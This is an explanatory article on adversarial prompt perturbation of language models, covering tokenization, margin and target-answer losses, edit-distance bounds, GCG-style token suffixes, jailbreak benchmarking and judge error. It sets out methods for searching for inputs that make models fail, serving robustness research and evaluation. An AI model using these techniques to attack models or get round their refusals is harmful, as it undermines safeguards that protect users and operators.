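# Adversarial prompt perturbation: changing a language model's input to raise a loss while keeping the text close to the original

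## Background: how a language model reads text and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial prompt perturbation is a small change to the text that a language model receives. A search procedure chooses a change that makes the model fail but keeps the meaning of the text. The change can be one letter, one word or a rewording of the whole text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, in which a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" was changed to "films".

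This work is part of the study of robustness, which is how well a model performs when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Testing with random typos estimates the model's average performance under small changes. An adversarial search looks for the text within the same small distance of the original on which the model does worst, and its performance there can be far below the average.

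### From characters to probabilities

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 36 characters and seven words. A model could read one character at a time, but that makes sequences very long. It could read whole words, but then its vocabulary (the fixed list of units it can represent) has to be huge, and it can't represent a word missing from the list. Most models today use tokens, which are a compromise between the two. Common words such as "the" get their own token, and rarer words are split into pieces, so "grandma" might become "grand" and "ma". The vocabulary also includes single characters, so that any string can be written in tokens.

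Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) summarises. The procedure splits a large body of text into single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats. The tokenizer, the program that splits new text, then applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries, just above the 256 possible bytes, to over 256,000.

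Each token has an integer ID. In the worked example of *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" have the IDs 7592, 2088 and 999. The integer carries no meaning, so token 2088 is no more like token 2089 than like any other. The model uses the ID to look up the token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table, and computes with that vector. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), the open models Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B have about 128,000 tokens with 8,192 numbers each and about 262,000 tokens with 5,376 numbers each, respectively, so each table holds more than a billion numbers.

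The embeddings of the sentence, together with information about word order, pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, so that the vector for "pie" comes to depend on "best" and "grandma". From the vector at the last position the model finally computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These output scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns scores s₁, …, s_N into probabilities for the next token:

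p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose the prompt asks whether the sentence about the pie is positive or negative, and the model assigns a score of 4 to "positive", 1 to "negative" and very low scores to everything else. The probability of "positive" is then about 0.95. The loss is the number that a search raises to cause a failure. It can be as simple as the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, which makes the loss here about 0.05. If a change of wording brought the scores to 2 for "positive" and 2.5 for "negative", the probability of "positive" would drop to 0.38, the loss would rise to 0.97 and the answer would be wrong.

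A gradient describes how the loss reacts to small changes in the numbers it depends on. For every number in the embeddings it gives a slope: how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases and all the others stay put. During training, the same calculus yields slopes for the model's weights, and the weights move. In a search for adversarial examples the weights stay fixed and the input moves. If e stands for all the embedding numbers of the sentence and η for a small change to them, then

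L(e + η) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · η

One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of many small changes without running the model on each one.

### Adversarial examples in images

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x:

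minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network mislabelled but a viewer could hardly tell from the original. In one set of 64 images, the average distortion per pixel was about 0.0065. The network AlexNet labelled the altered pictures in their illustration as ostriches.

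The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on the training images to zero with an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how cheaply the gradient supplies that direction. Their bound is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a limit of ε, the change that most increases the linear estimate of the loss moves every pixel value by exactly ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

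η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Their explanation is that small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight shifts the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output shifts by more than 10, although no value changes by more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image. In a test on a linear classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7, perturbations with a much larger ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

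Deep networks behave approximately linearly over short distances. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the linear estimate with the actual change in the output scores and finds excellent agreement for a small perturbation size ε. For larger changes, a search can take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes as better than a single step. The basic definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes one as a natural-looking input x̃ that produces a wrong output and whose distance from the original input x, ‖x − x̃‖, is very small.

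### What changes when the input is text

Two conditions make adversarial perturbation tractable for images. A pixel value is a number, so it can be changed by as little as the file's precision allows. A norm also gives a standard measure of a change's size, which agrees fairly well with what people see when changes are tiny. Text meets neither condition, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*.

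There is no word between "film" and "films". Replacing a token switches from one entry of the embedding table to another, which may move the input well outside the region where the linear estimate holds. One can still compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings and move them slightly, but the resulting vectors will usually not match any token. Two different sequences of text are also never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris and colleagues put it, whereas two different images can look identical to a person.

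A small change to the text can also make a large change to the tokens the model receives. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is one token. Adding a third "s" near the front splits it into two, and the second, "sembly", is a rare token. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured the effect over whole texts and found that, at the same rate of corruption, replacing characters at random disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words did. The size of a change therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. Even changes that disturb the tokens equally can affect the model differently, since Tao and colleagues also found that removing a content word then shifts the model's internal representation more than respelling one.

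There is also no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, note that inserting the word "not" is a single edit and can reverse a sentence's meaning. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, make the same point with the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" Changing 2p to 3p makes it a different question, while rewording it as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" changes most of the text but keeps the meaning. Counting edits therefore rates the first change as smaller, even though only the second preserves the meaning. A measure that compares meanings usually depends on another model, which makes errors of its own.

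### The general problem

With those reservations, images and text share one formulation. Let x be the original input, y the right answer, f the model and x′ a candidate replacement. The task is to

maximise L(f(x′), y) over texts x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ a valid text.

L is the loss, d is a measure of the distance between texts, and ε is the budget, the largest distance allowed. For an image, "valid" means little more than having pixel values within range. For a text, it usually means that a person might plausibly have written it, though only some studies allow misspellings.

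The problem has three parts: a loss that measures the failure, a bound that limits the distance from the original text and requires the changed text to be valid, and a search through the texts that the bound allows. It helps to consider these separately, because a method can get better results from a better search or merely from a looser bound. Guo and colleagues reverse the sign of the loss and minimise it, so it falls as the model goes wrong, but the problem is the same. Some searches look for any wrong answer, while targeted searches look for a particular one.

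The formula holds y fixed on the assumption that no permitted change alters the correct label. This assumption is usually safe when changes preserve the meaning, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

With a prompted model, we also have to specify which part of the input may change. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the input as an instruction P followed by a sample, the data that the instruction applies to. In the pie example, the instruction is the question about positive or negative, and the sample is the sentence about grandma. Perturbing the instruction can cause wrong answers on every sample it is used with, whereas perturbing a sample affects only one answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore add up the loss over a whole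 dataset and look for one altered instruction that raises the total.

Another option is to leave both parts unchanged and add text beside them. One test in *PromptRobust* appends "and true is true" five times to the end of the instruction. The number of edits is a poor bound here, because it grows with the length of the addition even though every original word stays in place. The addition should instead be judged by whether it bears on the answer. Some researchers look for a single short snippet that causes errors on any input it is attached to. Such snippets tend to be strings of unrelated words that any reader would notice.

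### Access to the model and the attack success rate

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients, as with a model that anyone can download. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as with most commercial services. If those outputs include scores or probabilities, the attacker can see that a change has brought the model closer to an error even while the answer is still right. If they include only the answer, the attacker sees no effect until the answer changes.

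Someone with poor access to a model can search for adversarial examples on a more convenient model and then try them on the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that an adversarial image made for one network often misleads another with a different design or different training data, and adversarial text also transfers to some degree. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts they had found using ChatGPT, because a direct search on GPT-4 would have taken too many queries.

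Researchers usually summarise a search by its attack success rate. This is the share of inputs for which the search finds a failure, counting only inputs the model handled correctly before they were changed, so that its ordinary mistakes are excluded. Liang and colleagues, for example, kept only the 347 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which all the models they studied favoured the right answer.

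Other papers report accuracy before and after the search, from which the attack success rate can be calculated. Guo and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. If the stories that BERT got wrong before the attack still count as wrong afterward, the attack success rate is (95.1 − 2.5) / 95.1, or about 97%.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack may change the text. Morris and colleagues took an existing synonym-replacement method with a success rate above 80%, kept its search procedure, and tightened its requirements on meaning and grammar until human judges were satisfied with the results. The rate fell below 20%, so most of the model's apparent weakness had come from changes that the stricter rules disallowed.

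### How the field developed

Spammers were getting past learned filters by adding innocent words to their messages as early as 2004. Systematic work on neural language models followed the results on images and increased from about 2017. Researchers mostly studied classifiers with a few possible answers, for tasks such as sentiment (is this review positive?) and entailment (does one sentence follow from another?), but they also studied reading comprehension and machine translation. Belinkov and Glass surveyed this work in 2018 and found that most attacks altered characters or words and were meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. Much of the work treated the model as a black box because gradients were awkward to use on text.

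From 2023, researchers turned their attention to models that take their task from a prompt. Zhu and colleagues adapted seven methods for perturbing samples to alter instructions instead, and produced 4,788 adversarial prompts across eight tasks. They said they wanted to imitate the slips and variations of ordinary users. Researchers then began using language models to find adversarial examples as well as testing them as targets. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) already describes PromptAttack, a method in which a model writes adversarial examples against itself. By 2025, Liang and colleagues were using one model to reword whole questions and a stronger one to check each promising rewording against the original. Because a rewording may replace nearly every word, they judged closeness by meaning instead of counting edits.

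## The loss and the form of the constrained problem

In the apple-pie example, the loss was the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. This is the cross-entropy, which training lowers and most early searches on text tried to raise. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, object that its value is a poor indicator of whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose a model sorts news stories into three topics and gives the right one a probability of 0.4. The model is still right if the other two get 0.3 each, and wrong if one gets 0.5 and the other 0.1, but the cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases.

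### Losses for classifiers

The margin loss avoids this by comparing the output scores directly. It is the best wrong score minus the right score:

L(x′) = max_{j≠y} s_j − s_y

The margin loss is negative while the model is right, and the attack succeeds when the loss reaches zero. Scores of 2.1 for the right class and 0.4 for the best wrong one give a loss of 0.4 − 2.1 = −1.7. If a changed text brings the scores to 0.9 and 1.3, the loss is +0.4 and the model is wrong. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss for ordinary classifiers. For a prompted model, it applies the same subtraction to the next-token probabilities of the possible labels.

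With only two classes, the cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, so the two texts above have cross-entropies of 0.17 and 0.91. Since one loss rises whenever the other does, a search that only ranks candidate texts will rank them the same way under both. The choice between them matters when there are three or more classes, when the search follows gradients, or when it adds a second term to the loss.

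The margin loss comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compare seven candidate losses for attacks on image classifiers. Four use the same subtraction, two on the scores and two on the probabilities. In tests on handwritten digits with randomly chosen wrong classes as targets, searches using either score version found a failure every time. Searches using the probability versions found one in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept pixel values within range. Carlini and Wagner attribute the weakness of probability-based losses to the shape of the softmax. Between an original image and its adversarial version, the scores change almost linearly, but the probabilities follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start, where a slope is most important for guiding the search.

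Papers differ in the sign of the loss and in whether they cut it off at zero. Hou and colleagues subtract the other way round, minimise the result and replace negative values with zero. Their loss therefore stays at zero once the model is wrong, and the rest of the search can be used to make the text fluent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't cut off the loss, so that when several candidates cause an error they can tell which does so most strongly.

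Each of these versions has a targeted form, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The targeted margin is the target's score minus the highest other score. If the right class scores 0.9, another class 1.3 and the target 0.2, the untargeted margin is +0.4 but the targeted margin is −1.1, so the model is wrong but doesn't give the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can build an untargeted attack from targeted ones by trying every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The choice of targets greatly affects a study's results. With their best loss, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 1.94 (in Euclidean distance) when they kept the easiest target for each digit, 3.47 with a random target and 6.03 with the hardest.

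### The loss of a chosen answer

A model that writes free text has no short list of wrong classes with one score each. The usual solution is to choose a target answer y* in advance and compute how unlikely the model is to write it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed on the assumption that the model has already written the earlier ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

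−log P(y* | x′) = −Σ_t log P(y*_t | x′, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1})

If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model generates it with probability 0.01. The loss is ln 2 + ln 5 + ln 10 = ln 100, or about 4.6, and half of it comes from the last token. The search tries to lower the loss, which is equivalent to raising the target's log-probability. Liang and colleagues try to raise the log-probability of a one-token target, the letter of the most likely wrong option.

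This loss has no fixed value that marks success. Adding a token to the target can't lower the loss, so values are comparable only for the same target. A model that always picks the most likely token writes the target if and only if each target token is the most likely at its step. A probability of 0.1 may be enough if the rest is spread over thousands of tokens, while 0.4 may be too low because another token has 0.5.

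### Three forms of the problem

The background section stated the problem as maximising the loss within a fixed distance ε. Two other forms are common. One looks for the nearest text on which the model fails, as Szegedy and colleagues did with images:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

The other drops the hard constraint and adds the distance to the loss, with a weight c that sets how much a failure is worth. For a loss ℓ that falls as the attack progresses, it is

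minimise d(x, x′) + c · ℓ(x′)

The forms can choose different texts from the same candidates. Suppose a search has only these to choose from:

| Text | Edits | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −1.7 |
| A | 1 | −0.3 |
| B | 2 | +0.1 |
| C | 4 | +0.9 |

With a fixed bound of one edit, the search chooses A and the attack fails. With a bound of four, it chooses C and the attack succeeds. The nearest text that makes the model fail is B, at a distance of two. For the penalty form, let ℓ be the amount by which the margin falls short of zero. With c = 1, A has the lowest total (1 + 0.3 = 1.3), so the attack fails even though B was available. With c = 10, A's total is 4 and B's is 2, so the search chooses B. If ℓ were the negative of the margin with no cut-off at zero, the search would choose C at c = 10, because increasing the margin would keep lowering the total after the model had already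 made an error.

A study that fixes a bound ε on the change reports a share of inputs, such as adversarial accuracy, which *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) defines as the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct under every permitted change. A study that looks for the nearest failure reports a distance, usually averaged over inputs. The individual distances contain more information than the share, because they can be used to count the inputs that fail within any given ε. A search may miss failures, so its success rate is a lower bound on the true failure rate, and the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

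An average distance can also mislead when a method fails on some inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a full and a faster version of their search on a BERT model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The faster version needed fewer character edits on average, 1.36 against 1.55, but it succeeded on only 89.6% of the inputs, against 97.0% for the full version, and the inputs it missed were the hard ones that need more edits.

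The penalty form gives a single quantity to differentiate, but it requires choosing a weight, c. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary, so they search for the smallest c that works. Studies on text often penalise something other than distance. Hou and colleagues put a hard limit on the number of replaced tokens and penalise replacements that make the text less fluent, while Guo and colleagues penalise both loss of fluency and drift in meaning.

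Results of this kind need at least two numbers. Hou and colleagues report the success rate and the perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. When they attacked BERT on news topics, two methods had almost the same success rate, 74.7% and 74.5%, but their texts had average perplexities of 147 and 303.

Even within one form, success rates depend heavily on the budget. Hou and colleagues tested several methods on BERT with film reviews and varied the share of words that each could change. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded on 14.6% of the reviews when it could change 5% of the words and on 86.7% when it could change 30%. Their own method succeeded more often at every budget, rising from 31.6% to 95.8%. If one paper reported TextFooler at 30% and another reported Hou and colleagues' method at 5%, TextFooler would look almost three times as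 effective despite being the weaker method.

### Limits on closeness and limits on length

All three forms use a distance to keep the new text close to the original. Some searches instead limit only how many tokens the attacker may add and where. One method in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers measure attempts to get round a model's refusals, may add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this limit allows about 10¹⁰² different additions.

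Most of these additions are gibberish. Liang and colleagues applied GCG, a search that adds tokens in this way, to multiple-choice questions. The model they used to compare meanings classified 96% to 98% of the resulting prompts as different in meaning from the originals. They also set 60 as the maximum perplexity for coherent text. The altered prompts exceeded this limit by 308 to 1,255 on average, depending on the model under attack, while the original questions exceeded it by about 1.

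A short, readable addition can also invalidate the test by changing the right answer y. Liang and colleagues give the example of putting "Respond falsely:" in front of a question. A model that then gives a false answer is following its instructions.

An attack that succeeds within a closeness bound therefore shows that the model fails on a text near one that somebody might have written. If the only limit is on length, success shows that some string of 20 tokens makes the model fail, which may matter for security but provides little evidence about how the model behaves for ordinary users.

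### When the loss and the answer disagree

A classifier's answer is wrong exactly when the margin is positive, but for a model that writes text, the loss usually depends on only the first token or the first few, and the model may not continue as expected. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They asked six chat models questions from MMLU, told them to reply with a single letter, and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written answer. The two differed on 51.4% of the questions for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral. Some answers opened with a word such as "Sure", and some were refusals. All six models date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but any model that writes a preamble can show the same effect.

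A longer target makes the loss a better guide to whether the attack will succeed, but still an imperfect one. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show a case in which the search raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60%, but the model did not follow that opening with the intended response. They call such a loss inconsistent because lowering it does not reliably improve the attack, so even a perfect optimiser could reach a low loss without making the model fail.

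In some settings the first token is a good guide to the rest of the answer. When Liang and colleagues started the models' answers with the wrong letter and let them explain the choice, the explanations tended to contain false statements. This test doesn't show whether a model would have produced the wrong letter by itself. Their definition of success therefore requires both a wrong option and an explanation that is false or misrepresents the question.

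Chance widens the gap further. Chat models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a prompt causes a failure with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one failure in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392. The figure of 392 comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which found a published comparison that gave one method a single answer per prompt and scored the other on the best of 392.

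Repeated tries can produce failures without any perturbation. Liang and colleagues allowed 30 tries per question and used only questions on which every model had favoured the right answer. Llama 3 3B still failed on 48.2% of the unaltered questions. Their rewordings raised the failure rate to 80.3%, so the perturbation added about 32 points. The gibberish additions lowered the rate to 6.3%, because they made the target answer less likely at first and the search never fully reversed that drop.

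Other studies instead require a prompt to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the same attack's success rate can drop sharply as the number of required repetitions rises from one to ten. A prompt that causes a failure half the time has a 99.9% chance of success if one failure in ten tries is enough, but a 0.1% chance if all ten must fail. The number of tries can also change which method looks better. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, the leading method was allowed up to 25 answers per request and its rival only one. When both were allowed five, the first method went from 32 percentage points ahead to 50 behind. It was also cut from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

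A search raises or lowers the loss on particular inputs and for a particular model. An altered instruction that causes errors on the hundred reviews used to find it may do less harm on a hundred new ones, just as a model can do well on its training data and badly elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the prompts, model and judge used to build an attack from those used to score it. If the two sets are the same, the success rate measures how well the search did, but not how well its result transfers to other prompts, models or judges. One precaution is to require a larger margin, as Carlini and Wagner do with a constant κ in their loss that makes the search continue until the target's score leads by at least κ. They use these high-confidence examples to test whether an attack transfers to another network.

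### Scoring sampled answers

A more direct approach is to let the model answer, score what it writes and look for a prompt that raises the average score. Geisler and colleagues write this as

maximise E[R(y, x′)], where the model draws y from P(y | x′)

R is the score that a judge, usually another language model, gives to the answer y. If R is 1 for one fixed answer and 0 for all others, the average of R is the probability of that answer, so the target-answer loss is a special case. If R is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every correct one, the average is the probability of being wrong. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question correctly with probability 0.6 and gives two wrong results with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. A search for the second wrong result starts from a probability of 0.1, while a search for any error starts from 0.4.

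A gradient cannot pass through a random draw, so the search samples several answers and computes the gradient of each one's log-probability with respect to the prompt. It then weights each gradient by the answer's score minus the average score of the others. If one of four answers is wrong and scores 1 while the others score 0, its weight is 1 and the other three each have a weight of −1/3, so the next step makes the wrong answer more likely and the right ones less likely. If all four are right, every weight is zero and the gradient gives no direction for changing the prompt. When each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, this happens 96% of the time, which is why Geisler and colleagues add answers of the desired kind to the sample.

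An attack can also target the worst answer in a set of samples instead of the average. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, and compare methods using equal amounts of compute because extra samples always help. The two goals can favour different prompts. If every answer to one prompt scores 0.3, and answers to another score 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the first has the higher average. But 30 samples from the second have a 96% chance of including an answer that scores 1.

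A judge makes the objective closer to the behaviour of interest, but it makes errors of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly flags more of the first model's good answers and misses more of the second model's failures. Searching makes this worse because it selects for high judge scores, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many answers can amplify false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good answers will flag at least one in a set of 50 good answers about 64% of the time.

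## Edit distance between texts

The simplest way to limit how much a text changes is to count edits. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Many papers call it the Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo".

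### Computing the distance

Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, but the distance between two texts follows from the distances between their beginnings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of x′. If one beginning is empty, the only option is to insert or delete every character of the other:

D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

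If the two beginnings end in the same character, that character costs nothing:

D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1)

If they end in different characters, the choice is between a deletion, an insertion and a replacement, and the cheapest one counts:

D(i, j) = 1 + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

A program can therefore fill in a table row by row, using only cells it has already computed. This technique is known as dynamic programming. For "form" and "from" the table is:

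| | (empty) | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cell in row "o" and column "r" compares "fo" with "fr". The last letters differ, so the cell gets 1 plus the smallest of the values above, to the left and diagonally above. Those values are 1, 1 and 0, so the cell gets 1. The bottom right cell gives the distance between "form" and "from", which is 2. Replacing both middle letters turns "form" into "from", as does inserting an "r" after the "f" and deleting the old one. Swapping two neighbouring letters is a common typing mistake, and a variant called the Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts it as a single edit.

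The number of cells is about the product of the two lengths, so two texts of 50 characters each need about 2,500. Edit distance is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is zero only for identical texts, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two texts is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A search that makes k edits therefore stays within distance k of the original, even if some edits undo earlier ones.

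### Characters and words

The same calculation works on any sequence of units, and speech recognition researchers apply it to words. Teaching material from Stanford University compares two transcripts of the headline "Spokesman confirms senior government adviser was replaced". One transcript adds "the" and leaves out "government", for a distance of 2. The other makes the same two mistakes and also replaces "confirms" with "said", "senior" with "older" and "replaced" with "fired", for a distance of 5. Replacing "confirms" with "said" is one edit when counting words but seven when counting characters.

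A single character edit can also count as two word edits. One search that Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran replaced the "a" in "charming" with a space, which substituted "ch" for the original word and added a second word, "rming".

Counting edits in characters instead of words can change which text counts as closer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare "This film is good" with "This film is bad" and "This film is goodd". Each variant is one word edit from the original, but the misspelling is one character edit away and "bad" is three, which better matches the difference in meaning. Perplexity under the language model GPT-2 gives the opposite order, with 137 for the original, 237 for the version with "bad" and 1,045 for the misspelling.

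### The edit ball

The edit ball of radius k around a text x is the set of all texts within k edits of it:

B_k(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k }

A model f is k-robust at x if it gives the same answer, f(x′) = f(x), for every text x′ in the ball B_k(x). Robustness is defined at one text at a time because a chain of single edits connects any two texts. A model that was 1-robust at every text would therefore give the same answer to all of them.

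To count the ball of radius 1, write a gap marker before, between and after the n characters of the text. This makes 2n + 1 places. At any one of them we may put one of the a characters of the alphabet or a gap marker. Putting a character in a gap is an insertion, and putting a gap marker over a character is a deletion. There are therefore at most

(a + 1)(2n + 1)

texts in the ball. With n = 50 and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, this is 28 × 101 = 2,828. Some choices lead to the same text. Deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo", for example, and replacing a character with itself changes nothing. Without these repeats at most 2,678 texts remain, including the original.

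For larger distances, Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove the bounds

(a^(k+1) − 1)/(a − 1) ≤ |B_k(x)| ≤ (a + 1)^k · (2(n + k) − 1)^k

The lower bound counts only the texts that result from adding up to k characters at the front, so it doesn't depend on n. The upper bound multiplies the number of choices at each step. For the same text of 50 characters and two edits, the bounds are 757 and 8,317,456. The upper bound is much closer to the actual number of texts, although it counts most pairs of edits twice, once in each order. With ten edits, the limit that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use in most of their tests, the bounds are about 2 × 10¹⁴ and 1.7 × 10³⁵.

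At distance 1, a computer can try every possible edit. The film reviews in those tests use an alphabet of 55 characters and have an average of 214 places where an edit can be made, which gives at most about 12,000 variants per review. A model that handles a thousand texts per second would finish in 12 seconds. At distance 2, the upper bound is about 146 million variants, which would take 40 hours per review. Longer texts and larger alphabets make even distance 1 slow to search. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that one earlier method of proving robustness runs the model on every single-character replacement, which can take tens of thousands of runs for one text.

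The formulas also hold for tokens, with the vocabulary as the alphabet. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token text has about 2.7 million one-edit variants, about a thousand times as many as a 50-character text over a 27-letter alphabet. Most of these variants contain a token unrelated to the rest of the sentence.

### When one character changes several tokens

A person who reads "fi1m" instead of "film" sees one wrong character, but the number of tokens that change depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that has learned to merge "f" with "i", then "l" with "m", then "fi" with "lm" turns "film" into a single token. In "fi1m", only the first merge applies, so the model receives three tokens, "fi", "1" and "m". The one-character edit therefore amounts to three token edits, a replacement and two insertions.

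Real tokenizers have many thousands of merges, but each merge still requires an exact match. In an example from *LiteToken*, adding a third "s" to "assembly" splits the word into two new tokens, so the character distance is 1 and the token distance is 2. The embedding table doesn't connect these tokens with "assembly", so the model must infer the intended word from the pieces and the context.

Characters from outside the English alphabet can have a larger effect, because byte-pair encoding starts from bytes and each such character takes up more than one byte. *Edit Distance and Word Rerepresentations* (Shi, 2026) writes "Hello world!" as 12 bytes, one per character, in the common encoding UTF-8. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" takes two bytes, and a zero-width space, which is invisible, takes three. If the tokenizer has no merges for those three bytes, inserting one zero-width space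 adds three tokens.

Older tokenizers can lose the character. The BERT models that Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked use one token for all unknown text, including some rare characters such as a currency sign. TextBugger, an earlier attack, exploits this. Between 17% and 50% of the sentences it altered contained the unknown token, depending on the dataset.

The tokens can also change while the text stays the same. The vocabulary of the small tokenizer above still includes the single letters, so someone who can send token IDs directly to the model can spell "film" as four tokens. The character distance is then zero, but the token distance is four. A tokenizer that applies its merges in a fixed order never produces this spelling, so the problem doesn't arise when a service accepts only text. However, models with different tokenizers may split the same text differently.

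### Small edits that change the meaning

Inserting "not", the example from Guo and colleagues, takes one word edit, or four character edits counting the space. Changing a single letter can also reverse the meaning. "This film is not worth seeing" becomes "This film is now worth seeing", and the correct label changes from negative to positive. A model that is 1-robust at the first sentence must wrongly label the second one negative as well, so a perfect robustness score at the first sentence would be evidence of a fault.

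Searches find such edits in practice. A baseline search run by Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed "likes" to "lies" in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their own search, Charmer, changed "not" to "Got" in a sentence about articles that were "not able to be searched". A reader may recognise "Got" as a typo for "not", but the text no longer contains the negation.

Changes to numbers are worse, because a wrong digit doesn't look like a mistake. In the example from Liang and colleagues, changing "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p" is one edit and changes the answer from 12 to 8. Their faithful rewording of the ten-word question takes six word edits, ignoring punctuation and capitals. A bound that allows this rewording also allows a search to replace any six of the ten words with any others.

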